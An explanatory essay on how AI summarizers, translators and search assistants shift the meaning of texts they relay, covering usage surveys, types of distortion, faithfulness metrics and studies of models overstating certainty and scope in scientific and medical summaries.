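# How AI summarizers, translators and search assistants change the meaning of the texts they relay

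## What happens to a text when an AI relays it to a reader?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that produces the version of a text that a reader sees. The original text, or source, may be a news article, a medical study, an email or a web page. The version may be a summary, a plainer rewrite, a translation or the answer to a question. People have always relayed each other's writing, and journalists and press officers exaggerate too, but software can now relay almost any text on request in seconds, and usually nobody checks the result before the reader gets it.

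Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given an article and an instruction such as "summarize this", the model produces its output one token at a time, each depending on the article, the instruction and what it has already written. Older "extractive" summarizers copied whole sentences from the article, but a language model writes new ones. It often reproduces phrases word for word, though nothing in the procedure forces it to. The model's wording, as well as the author's, therefore affects how certain, broad or approving the new version sounds.

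### How many people read AI versions

The biggest case is the AI Overview, the AI-written answer Google shows on its search results page. Google reported more than 2 billion users for it in July 2025 (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) and more than 2.5 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Google's chief executive told investors that its chatbot app, Gemini, had reached 1 billion users by late October (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). These are the company's own counts of reach, and a user who scrolled past an overview presumably counts the same as one who read it and stopped there.

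Surveys come closer to showing what people do. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (October 2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway*, by the report's lead author, Simon (2026), gives the main results. In the week before the survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-written answers in a search engine, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. The share who had used generative AI to get information rose from 11% in 2024 to 38%. In the six countries with earlier data, only 9% had used it for news, three times the 2024 share. Two thirds of respondents had not used an agent that carries out tasks by itself in the week before the survey, while 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had tried one as an experiment.

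The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, covers a second survey with many more countries. It puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, with 1% calling AI their main source of news. Much of what these users ask for is relaying. Among them, 34% have a chatbot summarize news and 30% have it make news easier to understand. Asked for their reasons, 33% mention translation into their preferred language and 35% mention compiling stories from different outlets.

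Judging by the two surveys, most people seem to encounter an AI version of a text without looking for one. Fewer than one in ten ask a chatbot for news, while more than half come across an AI answer during an ordinary search.

People who type a full question into Google will more likely than not get an AI answer, but most other searches, such as a footballer's name, don't return one. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI Overviews had spread from 7 countries to 229. In the United States, 67% of the 2025 queries got an AI answer. Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7% of the 55,393 queries they ran between March 13 and April 21, 2026. The difference probably comes from the kinds of searches used, not from a cutback by Google. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, where questions got an overview 64.7% of the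 time and everything else 9.5%, which implies that only about 8% of those searches were questions. Aral and colleagues drew on several collections of real searches, including one made up of questions.

### What each kind of system does to the source

A summarizer has to leave out most of the text. Cutting a 2,000-word article to 100 words removes 95% of it, and the instruction rarely specifies what to cut. If a document is too long for the model to process at once, the software may split it into chunks, summarize each one, and then have a model write the final version from those summaries, without the original.

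Notification digests on phones summarize several alerts in a line or two. They work from the text of the alerts, which are often headlines that somebody has already shortened. If a headline left out a qualification that the article contains, the digest cannot restore it. Merging alerts can also attach a name from one to an event from another.

Rewriters and simplifiers keep more of the content but change the vocabulary, and technical words often have exact meanings that their everyday substitutes lack. When a trial finds a new treatment "non-inferior" to an old one, it means the new one is not worse by more than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. A simplifier might well write "just as good", which is a stronger claim.

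A translator can change a text's meaning even without cutting or simplifying anything, because languages differ in what a speaker must spell out. Turkish has a verb ending that marks something the speaker heard from others or inferred. English has no such ending, so the translator must add a word like "apparently" or lose the doubt. Turkish also uses a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator working into English has to pick one. Readers who rely on a translation are usually the least able to check it for such changes.

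AI search answers are different because they draw on many sources at once. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents first and then having a model write an answer from them. It runs roughly like this:

1. Software turns the user's question into one or more searches.
2. A search system finds pages or passages, ranks them and hands the best ones to the model along with the question.
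3. The model writes an answer from that material.
4. The system attaches links to the pages that are meant to support the answer.

Xu and colleagues describe Google's version as a custom Gemini model combined with the company's ordinary ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Meaning can change at any of these steps. The search system may fetch a page about a slightly different question, or a passage without the paragraph that qualifies it. The model may join findings from two pages into a sentence that neither page supports. Readers also can't infer which sources the system chose by looking at the ordinary results underneath, because 29.8% of the domains that the overviews cited did not appear in the first page of results for the same search. Aral and colleagues describe the change for users as a move from navigation to synthesis, in which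 they read a single answer instead of choosing among sources.

A browsing agent collects its own sources. It opens a page, reads the text or a screenshot, picks the next link or search, and continues until it has enough to report to its user, who may never see any of the pages. During a long task, the pages may exceed what the model can hold at one time. Many agents then replace earlier pages with notes, so part of the final report is based on the agent's own summaries.

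### Matching the source and being true

An AI version of a text can lack faithfulness, which is agreement with its source, or factuality, which is agreement with the world. The two are easy to confuse, but an output that repeats a false claim from its source is still faithful, and a true claim is factual even if the source doesn't contain it.

If a local newspaper reports that the town's bridge opened in 1987, when it actually opened in 1978, a faithful summary will repeat the error. If the model learned the correct date in training and gives 1978 instead, the summary is true but unfaithful to the article. The correct date even counts as a hallucination, because that term covers any content that the source does not support.

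Which date a summary should give depends on the reader. A tourist wants the correct date, 1978, but someone checking the newspaper for mistakes needs to see the 1987 it printed, which a silent correction hides. The best summary would probably give the newspaper's date and flag it as wrong, though a three-line summary seldom has room for that.

Search answers show the same gap. Xu and colleagues broke the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can mark as supported or unsupported. They compared each claim with the pages cited for it and scored how credible the cited sites were. Answers that cited more credible sites were not much more likely to match what those sites had published. A site's credibility is only a rough proxy for whether a page is true, so the study did not directly test factuality. But the result suggests that Google could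 not make its answers faithful merely by citing better sources.

### The ways a meaning can shift

A constructed example helps to separate the kinds of change. Suppose that the report of a small drug trial contains this sentence:

> In 214 adults with mild asthma, the drug was associated with fewer attacks over 12 weeks.

Here are three ways in which an AI intermediary might relay it, also constructed:

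- A phone notification: "New drug stops asthma attacks."
- A plain-language rewrite: "A promising new drug may help people with asthma have fewer attacks, a study of 214 patients suggests."
- A search answer: "According to the health ministry, the drug cut attacks by 40% in 214 adults with mild asthma over 12 weeks."

| Kind of shift | What changes | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or added hedge | How certain the claim sounds | The notification drops the caution in "was associated with"; the rewrite adds "may" and "suggests" |
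| Widened scope | The group, time or setting that the claim covers | "Adults with mild asthma" becomes "people with asthma" in the rewrite; the notification has no limits at all |
| Correlation turned into cause | Two things that occurred together become a cause and its effect | "Stops", "help" and "cut" |
| Omission | Something that the reader needed is missing | The 12 weeks, in the notification and the rewrite |
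| Changed emphasis or tone | How favourable the same facts look | "Promising" |
| Lost or wrong attribution | Who stands behind the claim | The notification mentions no study; the search answer credits a ministry |
| Invention | The version contains something that the source does not | The 40% |

The notification is the crudest of the three, which may make it the easiest to distrust. The search answer is the only one with a made-up figure, yet it looks the most careful because it keeps the details a cautious reader looks for: the number of patients, the severity of their asthma and the length of the trial.

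The rewrite is stranger because it adds two hedges and still overclaims. The original sentence is definite that attacks were fewer but doesn't say whether the drug was the reason. "May help" makes the lower number of attacks sound uncertain and suggests that the drug was responsible. Someone who only counted hedges would rate the rewrite as more cautious than the original.

Some of these judgments also depend on how much text counts as the source. If the trial assigned patients to the drug or a placebo at random, "the drug cut attacks" may well be true, and another page of the paper may say so outright. The causal claim is unfaithful to the single sentence but might be faithful to the whole paper.

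Omission is the hardest kind of change to identify because every summary leaves things out. An omission changes the meaning when the missing detail would have changed the reader's conclusion. Leaving out the twelve weeks matters a good deal to someone with a lifelong condition, but sensible judges could disagree about whether leaving out the number 214 matters as much.

An AI answer can omit its sources entirely. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers showed references 92% of the time in general but only 50% of the time for queries about Covid. Luis Jiménez of Eurovision News, part of the European Broadcasting Union, argued that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Broadcasters have an interest in saying so, but a byline shows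 readers whom to hold responsible, and an answer that merges several sources may not include one.

An AI can also invent content with no source at all. Aral and colleagues recount a case in which researchers asked the AI search engines Perplexity and Arc about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. The search engines described the theory confidently, with graphs and bogus references.

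Real errors don't always fit into one row of the table. Aral and colleagues also cite a Google answer, spotted by the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, about the medical risks of abortion. The answer linked having an abortion to a fourfold risk of infection and a 2.4-fold risk of postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after a birth). The study behind it had found those risks in women who had chosen not to have an abortion. The claim is strictly an invention because the study does not support it, but a reader who looked up the two numbers would have found both in the study, reported for the opposite group.

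## How do researchers measure whether a summary is faithful?

A program that only compared numbers would have passed the abortion answer, because both figures are in the study. ROUGE, for years the usual automatic score for summaries, wasn't much better at catching such errors. It counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, which a person has written in advance. If someone changes "fewer" to "more" in the constructed asthma sentence, 15 of its 16 words (94%) still match, even though the meaning is reversed.

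Human readers easily catch a reversal like that. In human annotation, they see the source and the summary side by side and mark whatever the source does not support. According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), Maynez and colleagues did the first large study of this kind in 2020, on summarizers that write new sentences. They found that ROUGE scores did not track faithfulness. They also separated "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misstate something in the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add something the source never mentions.

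The labelled examples originally recorded how badly the summarizers of that time did. Those summarizers are long obsolete, but researchers still use the examples to test how well a model can check a summary. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training large language models, describes a yes/no test made from 1,250 of the Maynez examples and another made from 400 examples from a 2019 study by Falke and colleagues. The model gets an article and a summary and must answer whether the article directly supports the summary.

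### Entailment and question answering

Annotators are slow and expensive, so researchers wanted a program to do the comparison. One early kind tests for entailment, which means checking whether a summary sentence must be true if the source is true. A model trained on pairs of texts takes the source and one summary sentence, and gives a probability that the source implies the sentence.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) is an example of the method in current use. The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 200 clinical trials for three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries. A small entailment model then estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each summary sentence. The faithfulness score was the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5.

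With a cutoff like that, a sentence that scores 0.51 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. The probability also measures how confident the model is, not how serious an error would be. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* describes a similar problem with FactCC, an entailment metric from 2020 that can't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. A long sentence also gets a single label, even if four of its details are correct and one is wrong.

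In a question-answering check, software picks out names, numbers and other key phrases in the summary, writes a question about each, and looks for the answers in the source. For the constructed search answer about asthma, one question might be "By how much did the drug cut attacks?" The summary's answer is 40%, but the source gives no answer, so the check flags it. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, point out that these methods need a lot of computation and cover only part of a text. They check only what becomes a question, so they could easily miss the change from "was associated with" to "cut", which involves neither a name nor a number.

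### Counting supported claims

Many researchers have since moved to atomic claims. FActScore, a method from 2023, made the approach popular, and it works like this:

1. A language model splits the output into atomic claims.
2. A model compares each claim with the source and marks it as supported or unsupported.
3. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total.

Here is the calculation for the constructed search answer: "According to the health ministry, the drug cut attacks by 40% in 214 adults with mild asthma over 12 weeks."

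| Atomic claim | Does the source sentence support it? |
|---|---|
| The health ministry reported the result | No |
| The drug caused the fall in attacks | No |
| The fall was 40% | No |
| The patients were adults | Yes |
| There were 214 of them | Yes |
| They had asthma | Yes |
| The asthma was mild | Yes |
| The result covers 12 weeks | Yes |

Five of the eight claims have support, so the score is 5/8, or about 63%. But another person might reasonably split the sentence into four claims: the ministry reported it, the drug cut attacks by 40%, the patients were 214 adults with mild asthma, and the result covers 12 weeks. Two of those four have support, so the same answer would score 2/4, or 50%.

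Researchers have no firm rule for how finely to split a text into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a statement about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. It contains two claims, one for each state, but could be split further to extract "California exists". In a comparison that *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. Percentages from two studies that split texts differently are therefore hard to compare, even if both studies call the result a faithfulness score.

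A perfect score can be misleading too. Suppose another summary reads, "The drug was associated with fewer attacks in adults with asthma." The source supports all three of its claims (fewer attacks, in adults, who had asthma), so the summary scores 100%. But a reader with severe asthma would still think the trial included people like them, and a reader considering years of treatment would not learn that the trial lasted 12 weeks.

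The problem shows up when we measure coverage, the share of the source's claims that the summary keeps. The source sentence has six claims: the three above, plus the mildness of the asthma, the number of patients and the length of the trial. The summary keeps three of them, so its coverage is 50%. But coverage can't simply replace the first score, because a good summary of a long article should have low coverage.

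A summary can also mislead by presenting true claims in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues split summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell them in a different order. In their example, a man is violent, and then his girlfriend leaves him and goes out with someone else. The rearranged version says she went out with someone else first, so she seems to have provoked him, although every statement is true. FActScore, which checks claims one at a time, scored 50.45 at separating the correctly ordered summaries from the rearranged ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini scored 64.23 when it compared the whole texts. Both results date from May 2025 and rest on a small model, so a current one might well do better at comparing whole texts. A stronger model would help FActScore less, because its method ignores the order of claims.

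### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. It can check each atomic claim against the source, or compare the whole summary with the source and give one verdict. Unlike an entailment model, it needs only a prompt, with no special training for the task, and it can explain its verdict. This flexibility has made LLM judges the standard tool for large studies.

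Model judges have biases of their own. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that a judge's ranking of summaries can shift with the order in which it receives them (position bias) and with its tendency to favour its own writing (self-preference). In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to compare how certain two texts sound. To guard against position bias, they labelled the texts only "A" and "B", without identifying the original, and ran each comparison twice with the order reversed. If the two verdicts were opposite, they counted the pair as a tie.

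FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,719 requests that a model must answer from a supplied document. Three models from different companies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judge the answers, and averaging their scores should dilute any one model's bias toward its own answers. The judges first disqualify answers that do not properly address the request, even if everything in them is correct, and then compare the remaining answers with the document. Without the first step, a model could get a high score by saying very little.

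### Finding what a summary leaves out

LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on the notes that AI scribes write from conversations between doctors and patients. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a version with one known flaw. The flaw was a deleted statement of fact in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202. Eight judge designs then scored the notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the clean one when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

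The likely reason is that the judge can compare an invented claim with the source, while an omission leaves no text to check. Rewording the prompt and taking votes among several verdicts did not fix this. The judges improved when Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the conversation and then check whether each was in the note. The more sensitive of their two versions still found only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. People don't seem to have the same difficulty. In an earlier experiment with planted errors, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

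Two methods from November 2026 start from the source text. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) swaps a fact in the source for a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If the asthma source said "severe" instead of "mild", a summary that mentions mild asthma would become much less probable, while one that never mentions severity would hardly be affected. A small drop therefore suggests that the summary left the fact out.

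Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on old hospital summaries to predict which sentences from a patient's record clinicians would include in a summary. Their system flags sentences it rates as important that an AI summary does not cover. Two clinicians reviewed its flags for 25 hospital admissions. The summaries had an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each, counting every flag that at least one clinician confirmed.

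That is a lot for a document that might pass every check for unsupported claims. It also depends on the old summaries being a good guide to what matters. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. Those notes come from a different setting, but if hospital doctors also tend to leave out something important, a model that learns from their summaries will presumably treat it as unimportant.

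### What the benchmarks report

The best-known benchmark for hallucination in summaries is a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that also sells hallucination detection. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara's detector then gives every summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. These are some of the results from the launch of the current version in November 2025:

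| Model | Summaries counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 | More than 10% each |

These models are now a year or more old, so the table is a poor guide to what people use in late 2026. Still, a small, cheap model beat several of the most capable ones of its day, which suggests that greater general ability did not automatically make a model stick to its source. Rates were also higher for long and technical articles, and higher across the board than on Vectara's previous test, where the top models had similar scores. A model with a low rate on easy articles may therefore have a higher rate on harder ones.

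The percentage is a share of summaries rather than claims, so 10% does not mean that one statement in ten is wrong. It excludes articles that a model declined to summarize, which Vectara reports separately. The score has no penalty for omissions. Vectara instructs the model to use only information from the passage, draw no inferences and keep the tone, a far stricter prompt than the "summarize this" that an ordinary user might type. The whole result depends on one automatic detector. Vectara also hosts the code for FaithJudge, an LLM judge that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which introduced FaithJudge, attributes the need for it to the limitations of existing detectors.

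Newer figures come from products used in particular fields, and they are not comparable with Vectara's. Fox and colleagues report on a companion study, published in August 2026, of three commercial AI scribes. It found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Two of the three products described a physical examination in notes of telephone calls. Xu and colleagues audited Google's search answers in spring 2026 and found that 11.0% of their claims were unsupported.

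### Disagreement about the right answer

All these methods rely on human judgment, and people often disagree. When Belem and colleagues asked annotators which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic score can't be much more definite than these judgments, because there is no settled answer to compare it with.

Clear instructions help graders agree. When Fox and colleagues had two leading language models grade the importance of medical details, agreement was only 0.18 on a similar scale. It rose to 0.66 with a written rubric and a different pair of models. But the rubric also made the grades more severe, so the models agreed partly because someone had already chosen the cutoffs for them.

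The score also depends on how much of the source the checker uses. The constructed search answer scored 5/8 when checked against a single sentence. If the full paper supports both the causal claim and the 40%, the same answer scores 7/8, or 88%. Checking the full paper can also lower a score, if a table contradicts a summary that matches the abstract. A faithfulness score for a scientific summary means little unless the study specifies whether the checker had the abstract or the whole paper.

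Sometimes researchers can't get the full source. Xu and colleagues could collect only the visible part of 262 paywalled pages, so they may have marked some claims as unsupported when the evidence was behind the paywall. Those pages were under 1% of their collection and can't have changed the result much. An audit of answers about medical research would have this problem far more often, because the abstract is frequently the only free part of a paper.

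## Do AI summaries make claims sound surer or broader than the source?

Most of the models researchers have tested make claims sound surer or broader than the source, at least with scientific and medical text. These two changes are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a source reads, "The drug may have reduced attacks in these 214 adults." Rewriting it as "The drug reduced attacks in these 214 adults" makes the claim surer, while "The drug may reduce attacks in people with asthma" makes it broader. Two large studies measured one change each, so a model could do well in one study and badly in the other.

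### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues start from a score c, between 0 and 1, for how certain a text sounds. The change in a single text is:

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A model's certainty distortion is the share of its rewrites in which δ is not zero. For example, if a model made 30 of 100 sentences sound surer and 15 sound less sure, its certainty distortion would be 45%.

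The researchers couldn't measure c directly from a text, so they had their LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, estimate only the difference in c between two texts. The judge reasons about the words that signal certainty, then picks one of five answers, from "clearly" one text to "clearly" the other. If its two verdicts on a pair agree on the direction but not on the strength, the researchers use the weaker one.

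To check the judge, they gave 240 of the pairs to 129 annotators and compared each person's answers with the average answer of the others. The average annotator's correlation with that consensus was 0.34, and the judge's was 0.47. The judge therefore predicts the consensus better than a typical annotator does, but this is easy to achieve because the annotators agreed so little with one another.

In an earlier test with planted changes, the judge detected 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. But it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, calling 9 of them increases. That test used a simpler version of the judge, with three possible answers instead of five, but a model that preserved certainty perfectly would probably still not score zero.

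### What the models did to single sentences

Between March and May 2026, Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a New York Times journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source.

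| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

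Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both kinds of text. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but on X-rays it raised it three times as often as it lowered it. Llama, which had the highest average, raised and lowered certainty equally often on science and mostly lowered it on X-rays.

Many of the upward shifts come from changing one or two words. One paper said that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase said that it "is". In an X-ray report, a heart that "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range, became "a normal size". The news prompt led models to use stock phrases from science journalism. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence" for a way of regrowing tissue, but three of the five models wrote that scientists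 or researchers "have discovered" it.

The 75% figure counts every shift the judge noticed, however slight. If only the "clearly" verdicts count, the rates for news-style rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Upward shifts were still more common than downward ones in four of the five models.

The shifts were also most common in cautious writing. In the scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Shortening explains some of this, since hedges are easy to cut, but not all of it, because several models still raised certainty in about half of the news-style rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

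When each model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the results got worse after the first round only for the medical text. The results for the scientific text levelled off. On the X-ray sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, the wording changed from saying fluid around the lungs "could be" there to saying it "may be present", and then to saying it was present. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models had more hedges to remove.

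In a smaller experiment, the same five models paraphrased 500 whole abstracts or summarized each in one sentence, and the judge compared the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the model's version. Between 15.0% and 24.8% of those claims changed in certainty, a smaller share than in the sentence tests. But the changes were far more lopsided, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues have not checked this version of the judge against human readers, so the exact ratios may be inaccurate.

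### Larger models

Four of the five models are small, cheap ones, and one might hope that their bigger relatives are more careful. Belem and colleagues tested some of those too. These are their results for news-style rewriting, with the last column worked out by subtraction:

| Model | Certainty changed | Surer | Less sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
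| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Larger Claude models distorted less than smaller ones, mainly because they raised certainty less often. Larger Gemini models were hardly better than smaller ones. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as its nano version, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. The judge is also a GPT model, which is a reason to doubt this result, but an older classifier unrelated to GPT likewise found that GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

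Whether AI makes claims sound more or less certain depends on the task as well as the model, and the newest models could behave differently. On the X-ray paraphrases, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 16.2% of cases and lowered it in 2.8%.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found overstatement and excessive hedging in the same answers from more recent systems. Zyskind asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, whether research questions had already been studied. The main test used 40 questions from papers that had just appeared, so the right answer was no.

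The models often described an older paper as nearly answering the question. Of 43 such descriptions, 34 were wrong because the paper differed from the question in several important ways. In one case, GPT-6 Sol cited a paper on privacy decisions as covering a question about predictions from a handful of past choices, but the paper used far more of each user's history. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions.

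Yet the same systems understated their own conclusion. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct "no" for 98% of the questions when it had to answer yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. These percentages come from answers to questions, so they don't carry over to summaries. But they suggest that a very capable model can make a paper's findings sound broader than they are, even when it is able to recognize the mistake.

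### Measuring a change in scope

Most of the evidence on scope comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The four oldest models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025. Two of the researchers then marked a conclusion as "generalized" if it had any of these features:

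- **A generic statement**, which applies a result to a whole category without saying how many. "Parental warmth is protective" is one of their examples.
- **The present tense**, which turns what happened in a study into what happens in general.
- **A recommendation**, such as saying that doctors should offer a therapy when the source only reports that patients benefited.

A summary overgeneralizes if it has one of these features and the source does not. The researchers did not check whether the broader claim was true. A third person coded 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries, and largely agreed with the original coding.

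The clearest results come from summarizing 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, only 20% of which had a generalized conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that had one, first with a simple request to summarize and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
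| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made overstated summaries more common in every model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's rate nearly doubled. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

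Peters and Chin-Yee also report that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3's summaries as in the abstracts. In percentages, 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts generalized, so the summaries did it about four and a half times as often. A ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of percentages when the percentages are high. The odds of an 89% event are 89 to 11, or about 8.1, and the odds of a 20% event are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing one by the other gives about 32, and the researchers' statistical adjustments bring it to 39.

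The full articles had human summaries for comparison, written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of containing a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries.

### Is the abstract a fair baseline?

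In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the study's counts but questions what they mean. He argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually restrained, that a paper's discussion section often goes well beyond its abstract, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. On this view, the counts mostly reflect a difference between two kinds of writing.

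The study's numbers partly support him. Besides the 100 medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals shows that 88 of those 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion. With the simple prompt, so did 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 86 of Claude 2's and 83 of Llama 2's. Outside medicine, these four older models, the only ones with published counts for both groups, therefore generalized about as often overall as the abstracts did. They seem to have written in much the same general style whatever the source, and this style differed only from that of the medical journals, which usually report results in the past tense.

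The coding also counts each overgeneralization once, whether it is trivial or serious. DeepSeek changed a finding that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers to "is associated", but kept the patient group and the comparison. Llama 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "effective and safe" for young people with type 2 diabetes, but left out the doses, the 26-week limit and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor would care much more about the second change.

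Other evidence goes against Grawitch. A model summarizing only an abstract doesn't have the discussion section, so it must have added any broader claim itself. The summaries of full articles were also broader than the articles. The Journal Watch experts summarized the same research without broadening its claims, so a summary can be useful without doing so. Grawitch replies that these experts write cautiously for clinicians, which is fair, since the study had no human summaries for the general public.

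His claim about discussion sections is testable. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had the model GPT-OSS 120B read 14,149 articles from eight journals and rate how strongly each section stated the main result. The discussion was the most cautious section in six of the journals, and the sections were about equal in the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences. If these ratings are right, a model that sees only the abstract often starts from an inflated version of the result.

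Thelwall's result weakens Grawitch's premise but doesn't disprove it. Thelwall relied on one model's ratings and one publisher, and a discussion section can contain both a careful statement of the main result and speculation about other things. Grawitch's broader point still stands, because the study shows that summaries were unfaithful to their sources but doesn't show that their broader claims were false. For a medical trial, though, I would want evidence for the summary's broader claim, because doctors need the trial's limits to know which patients the result covers.

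Grawitch also ran the three prompts on the researchers' own paper with two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same overgeneralizations. He admits that a test on a single paper is only an anecdote.

### Prompts and temperature

The two main studies seem to give opposite advice about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend temperature 0 for important work because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with a temperature of 1, mostly by making claims surer.

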